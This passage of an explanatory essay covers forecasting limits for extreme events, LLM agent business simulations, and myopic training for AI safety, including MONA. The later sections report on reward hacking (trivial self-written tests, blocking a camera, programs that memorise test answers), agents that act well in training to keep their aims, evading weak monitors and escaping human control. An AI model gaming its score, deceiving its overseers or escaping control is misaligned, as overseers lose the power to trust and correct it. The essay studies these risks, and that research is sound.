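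Companies already sell longer forecasts to dam operators. NS Energy describes HydroForecast Seasonal-3, which uses machine learning to forecast several weeks to a season ahead, and says customers in 15 countries use its maker's platform. One utility used it to lower its reservoirs before a heavy snowmelt and avoided spilling water. This account comes largely from the maker's chief executive, so it is better evidence of demand than of accuracy.

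A more basic worry is whether a system trained on past data can predict events worse than any in that data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested this for weather in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They collected every case in 2020 where heat, cold or wind at a location broke the record for that calendar month set between 1979 and 2017. They found more than 160,000 heat records and tens of thousands each for cold and wind.

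Researchers compared three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with the European weather centre's physical model. Most of the AI models were more accurate overall, but the physical model was better at forecasting record-breaking weather at nearly every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. They behaved as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme weather in their training data. The pattern was the same in a second test year, 2018, for the models with forecasts available.

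The study covers forecasts made days ahead, not seasons ahead, and doesn't test rainfall or drought. It also tests only models that give a single forecast. Physics World reports that the team is now testing newer AI models that give a range of possible outcomes, which might do better. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) reported that, as of May 2026, Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, still considered physical models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

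River models can have a similar ceiling. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 196 Swiss river basins and tested it on rainstorms heavier than those in its training data. They calculated that the network could never predict a flow above 73 millimetres a day, although the training data included a flow of 183. When they combined a neural network with a conventional model of how water moves through soil and rivers, the predicted flow no longer levelled off in the same way. This evidence is about floods, but it suggests that forecasters worried about unprecedented droughts should also build some physics into their models.

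Machine learning can improve the first few weeks of a reservoir plan, and it may help correct a bias like Brazil's. It is less reliable for estimating the chance of a drought worse than any on record, and that chance can account for much of the water's value.

### Checking forecasts at the range that matters

Forecasters commonly judge a model by its errors one step ahead. In Brazil's Southeast, that would have shown a bias of 1.28 average gigawatts, less than a fifth of the bias at 24 months. Brigatto and colleagues recommend calculating the bias every month for each lead time from 1 to 24 months:

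$$\text{bias}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{t=1}^{n_k}\left(\text{forecast}_{t,k} - \text{actual}_{t+k}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of months ahead and $n_k$ is the number of forecasts that can be checked. A positive result means the forecasts were too high on average.

A two-year forecast takes two years to check. Fourteen years of data contain only seven separate two-year periods, so a few unusual years can look like a bias, and a real bias can take a long time to confirm. Shorter forecasts give an earlier warning. In the Southeast, the bias at six months was already more than half as large as at 24 months. Comparing the official forecast with a simple one, such as last year's flow, can also show that something is wrong before anyone knows the cause.

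A model can pass this test and still miss the extremes. ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026) reports that its machine-learning river model had almost no typical bias in total flow across 2,000 river basins and raised no false flood alarms, but missed some of the rarest floods. For a reservoir, a useful extra check is to count how often the actual flow falls below the 10th percentile of the forecast scenarios. This should happen about one month in ten. If it happens three times as often, the water value is probably too low, even if the average forecast is right.

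Street proposes that the grid operator publish its forecast errors for rivers and demand, along with the differences between planned and actual generation, costs and prices. Comparing the plans with what happened can reveal problems that checking the river forecasts alone would miss. If the rivers deliver the expected water and the thermal plants still have to run more than planned, the cause is something other than the river forecast, perhaps the planning model's omission of the transmission network.

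## Do language-model agents prepare for events beyond their next few steps?

Unlike the depot's software, a language-model agent usually runs in a loop with no set planning window. At each step, the model receives a block of text, called its *context*, containing its instructions, recent events and the result of its last action. The model writes out its reasoning and chooses an action. A program then carries out the action, adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

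A language-model agent's foresight depends on its training, on what is in its context and on whether anything makes it compare possible futures before acting. A model whose training rewarded only short tasks may have learned little about acting for a benefit months away. An agent can't follow a plan from March if the plan has dropped out of its context by June. And if it just picks the next action that looks most sensible, it may never consider where that action leads.

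A model can correctly predict a future need and still fail to prepare for it. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a test in which language models managed a simulated lender's finances. At the start of one run, GPT-5.4 read the accounts and concluded that the company had to slow its lending or raise money soon. It then ran a forecast with the default settings. The forecast showed cash rising for a year, and the model decided that it didn't need to raise money. It never returned to its original analysis, and the company ran out of cash in month 59.

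### Eleven years as a finance chief

The simulation, called EnterpriseArena, lasts 132 months. The company lends to consumers and starts with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers. Each month, the agent can make up to 20 enquiries and then take one action. It can close the books to get accurate accounts, ask investors or lenders for money, or do nothing. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

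A fundraising request can fail, and a successful one brings in 70% to 100% of the amount requested, one to six months later. An agent that waits to ask for money until the company is nearly out of cash will probably be too late.

Han and colleagues tested eleven models, running most of them about five times. Only 16% of the runs lasted the full 132 months, and five models never had a run that long. The table shows some of the results alongside those of two finance professionals who used the same tools.

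| | Runs that survived | Average months survived | Highest cash balance, average ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finance professionals | 100% | 131 | 181.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 | 100.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 96 | 54.2 |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 69 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 69 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 43 | 38.9 |

Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when economic conditions turned from good to bad. The professionals had raised money heavily in the first 20 months and built up more than $150 million, which was enough to survive the downturn. They asked for money in only four or five months of the simulation but closed the books in almost all the others, so they nearly always had up-to-date accounts.

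The agents couldn't look up when the downturn would come. EnterpriseArena based its economic conditions on real data from 2015 to 2025 but removed the dates so that models couldn't recognise events such as the pandemic, and its market tool showed only the past. EnterpriseArena therefore tests precaution, like holding back water in case of a dry year, rather than preparation for a known date.

The human result also needs some caution. The paper describes the two professionals and the two experts who checked the simulator in the same terms, with more than 8 and 14 years of experience. If they were the same people, they may have had some idea of what would happen in the simulation.

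The downturn is only part of the explanation, because some companies were in trouble before it. In the GPT-5.4 run, cash peaked at about $40 million in month 24 and fell to $1.9 million by month 34. The early rise was a warning sign, since cash was building up because the company's stock of loans was shrinking, which left fewer loans to earn interest later. Qwen3.5-397B ran repeated forecasts but didn't request funding until month 33, when the company had $261,000 left. The depot's software also acts too late when it starts ordering in week 17.

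Other errors had little to do with planning. In month 58, GPT-5.4 described cash as healthy at $6.3 million, which was the previous month's figure. The company had $0.55 million, which a single enquiry would have shown. The agents also lost their conversation history every month, so they had only their own notes to remind them of a plan.

Survival doesn't prove foresight either. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smallest models, did best partly because it started requesting money by month 3. Its stated reason was to make more loans, not to prepare for bad times, but the money still protected the company.

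### Missed demand and postponed investment

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had seven models run a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days. The models choose from 96 products, each with five possible suppliers. The shop starts with a budget of 30,000 and pays 600 a day in rent. Deliveries take time, stock expires, and customers return poor-quality goods.

Even in each model's best run, only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept the shop open for all 180 days. GPT-5.5 finished with the highest net worth of any model, 24,351, which was less than the starting budget. A hand-written policy reached 131,510, though it had access to simulator data that the models didn't.

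For each day, the researchers checked whether the agent had paid any attention to the products that sold best or ran out. The agents missed between 33% and 88% of these cases. They dealt with at most eight products a day, though the shop's shelves had room for 40. An agent that overlooks its current best sellers is unlikely to have stocked up on the products that will sell well next month.

The agents also returned to products they had already dealt with less often than the hand-written policy did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro acted again within seven days for 73% of these products and GPT-5.5 for 44%, compared with 99% for the policy. This isn't always a mistake, because a well-stocked product may need nothing for a week. When a problem did occur, such as a product running out or expiring, both models later attended to it in more than 99.5% of cases, about the same as the policy. The evidence that these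 two models follow up poorly is therefore weaker than the evidence that their attention is narrow.

The choice of supplier is a clearer sign of short-sightedness. Across all runs, agents chose the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the best-quality one 22% of the time. A low price saves money immediately, but poor quality costs money later through returns and bad reviews.

*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) describes an agent that saved when it should have spent. The simulation is based on a board game in which players trade resources, convert them into other resources and bid for colonies and technologies that increase later production. Only final holdings count toward the score, so a good player invests early, lets production grow and turns it into points in the last rounds. The models tested ranged from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

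In a game that Feng and colleagues present as typical, the agent conserved resources and kept a balanced inventory. Each decision looked reasonable on its own, but the agent bought too few productive assets early on and had little to turn into points at the end. The researchers ran a 20-game tournament as well as games in which every player used the same model, but they don't say how often the problem occurred.

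### What looking ahead changes

In these simulations, an agent can fail because of poor planning, missing information, bad luck or lost notes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the planning in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. In their main task, an agent answers questions by following links in a database of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The part of the database given to the agent always contains a path to the answer, every link has a known destination, and nothing is random.

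The researchers identified traps, which are links that look like the best next step but lead away from the answer. They then compared four ways of choosing, using the same models:

- **Step by step:** take the link that scores best now.
- **Beam search:** keep several partial paths with the best scores so far.
- **Lookahead:** follow each candidate link a little further before scoring it.
- **FLARE:** simulate several futures, normally three steps deep, have the model compare them, and use the results to choose the first step. Then take that step and repeat.

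FLARE is a form of receding-horizon control, with a language model proposing the actions and judging the outcomes.

| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Step by step | 56% | 1.6 | 5% |
| Beam search | 72% | 2.0 | 11% |
| Lookahead | 24% | 2.8 | 22% |
| FLARE | 18% | 3.2 | 30% |

Beam search kept more options open but didn't avoid the traps, because it ranked paths by the same short-sighted scores. The first step mattered most. When every method had to start with the correct link, they all did equally well, and when they had to start with a trap, they all failed.

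Wang and colleagues also prove that there is no limit to how much reward an agent can lose by choosing step by step. Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. One has a slightly higher score but leads to no reward, while the other leads to a reward of $M$ one step later. An agent that looks only at the scores gets nothing, however large $M$ is. Beam search that keeps ten paths fails in the same way if eleven dead ends score higher than the rewarded action. An agent that looks one step past each action finds the reward and chooses correctly.

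Lookahead has its own worst case, in which the reward lies just beyond the last step it considers. If a task has $H$ steps and the agent looks $k$ steps ahead, there are tasks on which

$$\text{loss} \ge R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor ,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward available in one step and the brackets mean rounding down. For a 21-step task and three steps of lookahead, the agent can miss the equivalent of five full rewards. The depot's four-week planner has the same weakness in week 16.

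These proofs show that such tasks exist, but not that they are common. They also assume that each action's score excludes later consequences. If the score accurately included them, picking the best-scoring action would be the right policy, just as an exact terminal value made a one-week planner optimal for the depot.

Wang and colleagues' own results suggest that training may give a model something close to such a score. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, a simple step-by-step agent succeeded 61.3% of the time and FLARE 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE's explicit search.

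The database experiments used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, all much weaker than the leading models of 2026. Current models can also write out and compare several plans before their first action, which a single score per step doesn't capture. But the database task also made lookahead unusually easy. A shopkeeper's agent can't predict exactly what a price change will do, so errors in its simulated futures would build up with each step.

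### Newer models and longer simulations

More recent tests show that the best agents look ahead, but not reliably. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Demand changes with the calendar and the economy, research takes days or weeks to produce results, and customers unhappy with the product may not leave right away.

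The strongest agents wrote programs to forecast customer losses and future cash under different scenarios. They did this without being forced to, which is evidence against the idea that language models can only react to the present. But only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above $1 million in their best runs, and none matched a program that followed fixed rules. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first, then became more passive once it had built up a cash reserve, and it had lost all its customers by the middle of the simulation.

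*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether agents prepare for known dates. Its agents run a cross-border shop for 30 simulated days that stand for a year. They can look up a calendar of festivals such as Ramadan, Singles' Day and Black Friday, each of which changes demand for particular products. Some products also require a permit to be sold in a given country. Permits take time to arrive, and selling without one brings a fine that rises with each of the first few violations.

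The researchers ran 15 models ten times each, with $80,000 of starting capital. The shop lost money in 51% of the runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average final net worth of $188,488. The best strategy written by human experts reached $436,195 using only information also available to the agents.

The permits test whether agents act far enough in advance, and the strongest models mostly passed. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 paid no fines in any run, and GPT-5.6 Sol paid almost none. MiniMax M2.5 paid $51,750 on average, nearly two-thirds of its starting capital. A fine could mean that an agent applied too late or that it never checked the rules. Still, the strongest models' results show that some current agents can meet a written requirement that needs advance preparation.

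The study has no comparable result for the festivals because its main comparison of skills doesn't measure preparation for them separately. An agent could make a good profit without stocking up for any festival.

A better-known test is Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an agent that runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, with each model's score averaged over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, demand varies with the season and the weather, and agents can write notes and set reminders because older text drops out of their context. In that summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average balance at the time, $7,204, ahead of GPT-5.4 at $6,144.

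Newer models have since taken the lead. Slides from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), show Claude Opus 4.7 finishing highest, ahead of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a later test. The machines competed with one another in that test, so its scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

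These are good results for staying organised over a simulated year, but only weak evidence of seasonal planning. An operator can restock a vending machine fairly quickly, so an agent can probably wait until summer to buy more cold drinks without doing any harm. A high balance doesn't show how the same agent would manage a heat store that takes months to fill.

### Agents in real shops

The real deployments reported so far provide little evidence about whether agents plan for seasonal changes. IntuitionLabs describes Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude agent run a small office shop in San Francisco for several weeks in mid-2025. The shop lost money at first because of a badly designed discount scheme and other errors.

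In another trial, one agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices while a second acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and was ruined after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. These purchases were already bad when they were made, and planning for the next season would have made no difference.

There seems to be no documented case of a language-model agent missing a seasonal hazard in a real deployment. This doesn't show that agents prepare well, since Project Vend was too short to include a change of season and an office shop has little to prepare for. An agent that managed a farm or a heating system for a full year would provide much better evidence.

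### Making an agent prepare

Training on longer tasks might help an agent plan further ahead, though some AI safety researchers would rather train agents to be myopic. Designers who use an existing model can also make preparing for later events part of the agent's task.

The simplest way to help an agent prepare in time is a written calendar that gives both the date of the event and the date when preparation must start. For the depot, "start ordering in week 9" is more useful than "the storm season opens at the end of week 20", because the agent doesn't have to work out the lead time. The reminder should reappear in the agent's context automatically, so the agent doesn't have to find an old note.

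Existing tests include some of these aids but don't show how much the aids help. EnterpriseArena gave agents a notepad, and Business Arena gave them a calendar they could check. Neither study's main results compare the same agents with and without the aid. GPT-5.4 failed even though it had written the correct warning itself, which suggests that a written warning isn't always enough.

A minimum reserve can cover events with no known date. Suppose the lender in EnterpriseArena could lose $3 million a month in a downturn, slightly less than GPT-5.4's company lost in the months before it failed. Suppose also that the agent can request money once a month, with a 50% chance of success each time. The first five requests would all fail only about 3% of the time. The fifth request would come four months after the first, and the money could take six more months to arrive. The company therefore needs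 enough cash to cover ten months of losses, or $30 million. It starts with $15 million, so the agent should begin raising money immediately.

This rule sets a terminal target for cash and doesn't require anyone to predict the downturn. A program could check it every month, regardless of the model's reasoning. Han and colleagues didn't test a rule like this.

Researchers have tested forced lookahead only a few steps ahead. On Wang and colleagues' hardest set of database questions, FLARE raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8%. But three steps would cover only roughly half a day in Vending-Bench 2, where a year takes about 2,000 turns. To look ahead to winter, the agent would have to simulate weeks or months at a time and leave out most of the detail, as the two-layer planners for energy storage do.

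The designer could also give the long-range decisions to an ordinary optimiser with a terminal value. The language model would read messages, negotiate with suppliers and gather forecasts, while the optimiser decided how much stock to hold. None of these studies tested this combination. Hand-written programs did well in CEO-Bench and Business Arena, which is encouraging, but each was written for a particular simulation, and a real business is harder to capture in rules.

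The model could write part of that program itself. In Business Arena, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a pricing program that calculated the full cost of selling each product in each country and rejected any price with a margin below 15%. A similar program could reject any plan that leaves the tank below its minimum for the week, and it would still apply the rule after the original reasoning had dropped out of the model's context.

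## Why would anyone make an AI short-sighted on purpose?

The depot's software plans only four weeks ahead, so it does nothing in week 9 for a benefit in week 20. Some AI safety researchers see this limitation as a possible safeguard. A system that gives no weight to distant benefits has no reason to do harm to get them, such as by misleading its supervisors this month to gain more freedom to act next month.

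### What a long horizon can reward

The worry starts with *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) separates one-step hacks, such as a chatbot flattering users to get good ratings, from multi-step hacks, which need at least two actions, none of which would be enough alone.

Suppose a learned agent orders the depot's fuel and is charged $100 for each unit that the tank's gauge shows as missing in week 20. If training rewards a low total cost over all 20 weeks, the agent may learn to tamper with the gauge in week 3, buy no fuel and still get an excellent score in week 20. If training scores each week separately, tampering in week 3 gains nothing, because the charge comes 17 weeks later. The agent could still tamper in week 20, when a single action would be enough to lower that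 week's charge.

Supervisors have more trouble catching hacks that take many steps. There are many more sequences of actions than single actions, and an early step can spoil the evidence people need to judge a later one. A long sequence can also lead to situations no human has seen, where people have little to rely on except the score.

For very capable systems, the same reasoning extends to gathering resources and escaping control. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that if an AI aims to maximise its reward and humans may at some point withhold it, the AI has a strong incentive to remove them from the process if it gets the chance. According to LawZero's *Michael Cohen*, a profile of the lead researcher, his theoretical work found that, under several assumptions, advanced long-term planners would probably interfere with their own observations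 and outcompete people for resources to keep doing so securely. With a short enough horizon, most of the gain from a takeover would come too late to affect the system's choices.

### Short training doesn't guarantee a short-sighted system

A system has *episodic myopia* if it chooses actions based only on their results within the current training episode. An episode is the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit, such as one conversation or one day of running a shop. Training may not produce this kind of myopia, because it selects only among behaviours, and a system with longer-term aims can also score well. Many people nonetheless expect it by default, because nothing after the episode changes the score.

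A shop agent scored each evening on the day's sales may still learn to pursue sales beyond that day. "Sell as much as possible" is a simpler aim than "sell as much as possible before midnight", and the two can produce the same behaviour in training. If the agent is a language model, it has also learned from text full of people with long plans, and may reproduce their ambitions when it acts as a shopkeeper.

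Developers may lengthen an AI's planning horizon without meaning to. If they train a hundred agents on daily scores and keep the ones that did best over two months, they favour agents whose actions pay off on later days. David Krueger and colleagues have produced this effect in small experiments. Engineers who adjust their training methods based on long-run results may produce a weaker version of it.

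An agent that values only today's sales could also promise a favour tomorrow in return for a large order today. It would then have to act with tomorrow in mind to keep that promise.

A more worrying possibility is an agent with the wrong aim, such as selling only one brand. If the agent gives weight only to today, it will pursue that aim openly and lose points in training. If it gives weight to the future, it has a reason to behave well during training to keep training from changing its aim. Training could therefore favour the far-sighted agent because it scores better today. All these routes are possible, but the arguments for them don't establish how likely any of them is.

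In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes this kind of scheming more likely, even when the training episodes are short. This is awkward for anyone who wants a myopic system to do long tasks well, because the score then has to include some judgement about the future.

### MONA: a short-sighted agent with a far-sighted overseer

An agent that learned only from each week's bill would be useless at the depot, since buying fuel in week 9 just makes that week more expensive. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, adds a person or program that looks ahead on the agent's behalf, called the overseer. Training goes as follows:

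1. The agent takes an action, such as ordering 5 units of fuel.
2. The environment returns an immediate reward, which here is the week's cost with a minus sign.
3. The overseer estimates how much the action will help later and adds the estimate to the reward. The overseer may read the agent's explanation but doesn't use the observed outcome.
4. Training makes the action more or less likely according to this sum alone. Rewards from later steps have no influence on it.

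In situation $s$, the agent therefore learns to choose the action $a$ that gives

$$\max_a \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead adds up the rewards that actually follow, all the way to the end of the task.

An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly could raise the agent's score. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the action's immediate result, reward and approval, but not any later situation or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control everything up to the end of the task.

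The agent can still gain by making a poor action look good to the overseer. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, so a model that acquired a long-term aim in some other way could still pursue it.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on 649 short programming problems and kept 500 more for evaluation. For each problem, the model first wrote ten tests, and a separate copy of the model scored them for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model then wrote a program, and its score depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed. The researchers instructed the model to act like a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems for training to make a visible difference.

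Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same scores, but under ordinary training the program's score also reinforced the choice of tests. After about 500 training steps, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned its input unchanged.

These programs scored high in training but did badly on the researchers' own tests. MONA produced lower training scores but better programs. The comparison used ten runs of each method, with different random seeds.

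This result depends partly on the model that scored the tests. In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) pointed out to David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, that a rater checking only for correctness would give full marks to a trivial but correct test. Lindner replied that the rater probably also gave higher scores to thorough tests, although it wasn't told to. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA removed the benefit of writing easy tests, but the rater's slightly higher scores for better tests probably helped too.

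A second experiment used a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent should push in one box and stop. But it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box, pushing in the other, and then pushing in the first.

The researchers calculated ideal approval from a player that always did the task as intended. With this approval and a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in one box. With longer horizons, it increasingly learned to block the camera.

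They then added random noise to the approval, to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without any hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do anything useful, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

The safe range of horizons also depended on how hard it was to cheat. When the researchers changed the game so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, longer horizons became safe. In a real task, nobody knows how many steps the shortest way to cheat takes, so the designer has to guess cautiously.

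The same contrast between ordinary training and MONA appeared in a third experiment, in which a model reviewed loan applications and was not allowed to consider nationality.

### The case against myopic training

Richard Ngo questioned myopic training in a 2020 post that Farquhar and colleagues cite. One of his objections was that it demands more of the supervisor. In ordinary training, a supervisor can wait for the reply to an email before judging whether the agent should have sent it. In myopic training, the supervisor has to judge the email immediately, and so has to predict what the agent could otherwise have learned from experience. For difficult tasks, the supervisor may need to understand more than the agent does.

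He also argued that myopic training needn't produce short-sighted thinking. To predict what a far-sighted supervisor will approve of, an agent may have to work out the long-term consequences itself. There is a mathematical version of this point. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $s'$ be the situation that follows. An ordinary agent with discount factor $\gamma$ would have the same best behaviour if its reward were

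$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

Every approval function therefore has an equivalent ordinary reward, at least if the agent can't interfere with its own training. If one leads to dangerous behaviour when the agent optimises it perfectly, so does the other.

Ngo's third objection is about manipulation. Filan put a version of it to Lindner, using the example of an AI that writes a book one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor imagines how the book will continue. If the imagined book contains propaganda for AI, and the supervisor finds the book persuasive or just expects it to sell, the first paragraph gets a high score. The AI then benefits from a long manipulative plan, even though the supervisor scored only one paragraph.

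Defenders of myopic training generally accept that it doesn't guarantee myopic thinking, but they mainly argue that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in reward. At the depot, a reward based on a faulty gauge makes tampering the best plan available, and a long search may find it. With approval, an overseer who overvalues fuel by 10% makes the agent buy slightly too much or too early. The agent would gain nothing by touching the gauge unless the overseer saw some merit in it.

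Lindner's defence is similar. The early steps of a multi-step hack usually look strange to a person, even one who can't tell what they are for. Under MONA, a strange step needs approval on its own merits, while in ordinary training a large reward at the end can make up for it. A very capable system might make a bad plan look good, but Lindner expects the strategies that training finds by default to look worse to humans than an honest plan.

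Ngo answered that a supervisor who wants good results will eventually score actions by their predicted consequences, and will approve of gaining power whenever it seems useful. One MONA experiment supports part of this concern. When the researchers computed approval by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring the result, multi-step hacking returned. MONA's protection therefore depends on keeping actual outcomes out of the approval, as well as on the short horizon. That makes the drawback Ngo described hard to avoid.

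### When its inventors would use it

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may reduce performance. They give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its "Move 37" looked like a blunder to top players at first, so a human overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA rules out bad strategies, but also good ones that people can't understand.

It also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. They recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, though they don't know how small that would be for a system far more capable than people.

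For these reasons, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could usually find and fix. They advised better monitoring first, except where a property was so important that even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. Training an agent against a weak monitor can teach it to evade the monitor, which they compare to breeding resistant bacteria with weak antibiotics.

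Later work suggests that reward hacking is common even without special training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) converted classic safety problems into text and found that language models already gamed the visible score. Reinforcement learning widened the gap between that score and the hidden safety objective, because the models settled on locally rewarding strategies before they discovered safer ones. A shorter horizon might not prevent these failures, since the bad strategy is rewarded immediately.

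*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests, but does not show, that reward hacking may get worse in longer tasks, where a model can exploit the reward through a series of actions. It proposes this as a topic for future research.

The most direct follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), uses the same camera game. The original experiments used ideal approval, which no real overseer can supply. Heath trained one simple model to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The first two rows below come from the original team's published data, and the third is Heath's best run with learned approval.

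| Training method | Blocked the camera and hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat. Heath's runs were also short, at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. Longer training might produce a useful agent or bring back the hacking.

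### Approval as a terminal value

In MONA, the overseer's approval serves as a terminal value because it represents the value of everything after the agent's single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the one-step agent acts optimally over the whole task if the approval for each action equals the true value of the situation it leads to, assuming the best possible decisions afterwards. The proof uses Bellman's principle, which also justifies terminal values.

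The paper doesn't discuss seasons, but its equations imply that a seasonal constraint can reach a myopic agent through the overseer's approval, without any change to the agent's own horizon. This works only if the overseer knows about the season and gives it the right weight.

To test this with the depot example, suppose a MONA agent places one order a week and has learned to maximise its score perfectly. Its immediate reward includes the costs of fuel and storage, plus the charge for missing fuel in week 20. The table shows what happens with four overseers.

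| What the overseer believes | First order | Fuel when the season opens | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The correct date and delivery limit | Week 9 | 60 units | $990 |
| Fuel is very valuable from the start | Week 1 | 60 units | $1,470 |
| The supplier can deliver 10 units a week | Week 15 | 30 units | $3,405 |
| There is no storm season | Week 20 | 5 units | $5,555 |

The third overseer knows the date but gets the lead time wrong. The overseer assumes that 10 units will arrive each week and fill the tank in six weeks, and so sees no need to buy before week 15. Only 5 units a week arrive, so the tank is half full when the season opens.

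With the last overseer, the agent does even worse than the original four-week software, which cost $4,250. Giving the agent its own four-week horizon would bring the cost back down to $4,250 but also allow hacks that take up to four weeks.

Ordinary reinforcement learning could do better than the forgetful overseer. After a season with a $5,500 charge for missing fuel, training would start to favour earlier orders, and with enough seasons the agent could learn to begin in week 9 without being told why. But a real depot has only one season a year, so it would need to train the agent in a simulator that includes the storms.

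Learning from outcomes is therefore most useful when the data contain a pattern the overseer hasn't noticed. In the building with the undersized borefield, for example, an overseer who approved plans one week at a time might well have marked down the extra summer cooling as a waste of energy. An agent that learned from five simulated years could have found that the cooling saved gas in winter.

The overseer can also learn from a bad year. If the depot runs short, a manager can find out why and approve earlier orders next time. The outcome then affects what the manager approves, but only through an explanation that a person has understood and checked.

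Automating the correction would be riskier. Suppose a program gave higher approval scores to whatever actions had come before low recorded costs. If the agent had once tampered with the gauge, by accident or during exploration, the program would give tampering a higher score too. This would recreate the problem that MONA was meant to prevent.

### Is long-range planning worth the danger?

Some researchers doubt that an AI can be good at long tasks without the kind of foresight that makes it dangerous. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* argues that an AI that carries out long plans and keeps finding ways around obstacles is almost certainly optimising strongly for particular results in the world. If that is right, a truly short-sighted AI would be safe partly because it couldn't do much.

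MONA is an attempt to avoid this choice by moving much of the foresight to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do from each situation, an agent that optimises it perfectly will do at least as well as the expert, so MONA can improve on imitation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will match one that learned from outcomes over the whole task, and the researchers expect that it will usually earn less reward.

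In *Science* in April 2024, Cohen and colleagues proposed that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They are concerned that even an agent with an ordinary commercial goal becomes dangerous when it is capable enough to take control of its own rewards. *Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a commentary on the article, quotes their example of an agent that learns to maximise profit on an online retail platform.

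Cohen and colleagues propose a ban rather than a testing requirement because they think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. To find out whether an AI would escape human control, a tester has to give it a chance to escape, or something that looks like one. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a statement from the lead researcher's institute, explains that a real chance is unsafe and that a sufficiently capable system might recognise a fake one and behave well.

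*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) finds the case against such agents compelling and describes them as systems that could plan over long periods far more effectively than people. By that description, the length of the plan can't be the only test. Brazil's reservoir software plans 60 months ahead, probably better than anyone could by hand, but it only calculates values for water and can't act against the people who run it. A rule based on horizon length alone would cover that software and could miss an agent that planned only a month ahead but had access to money, computers and the people supervising it.
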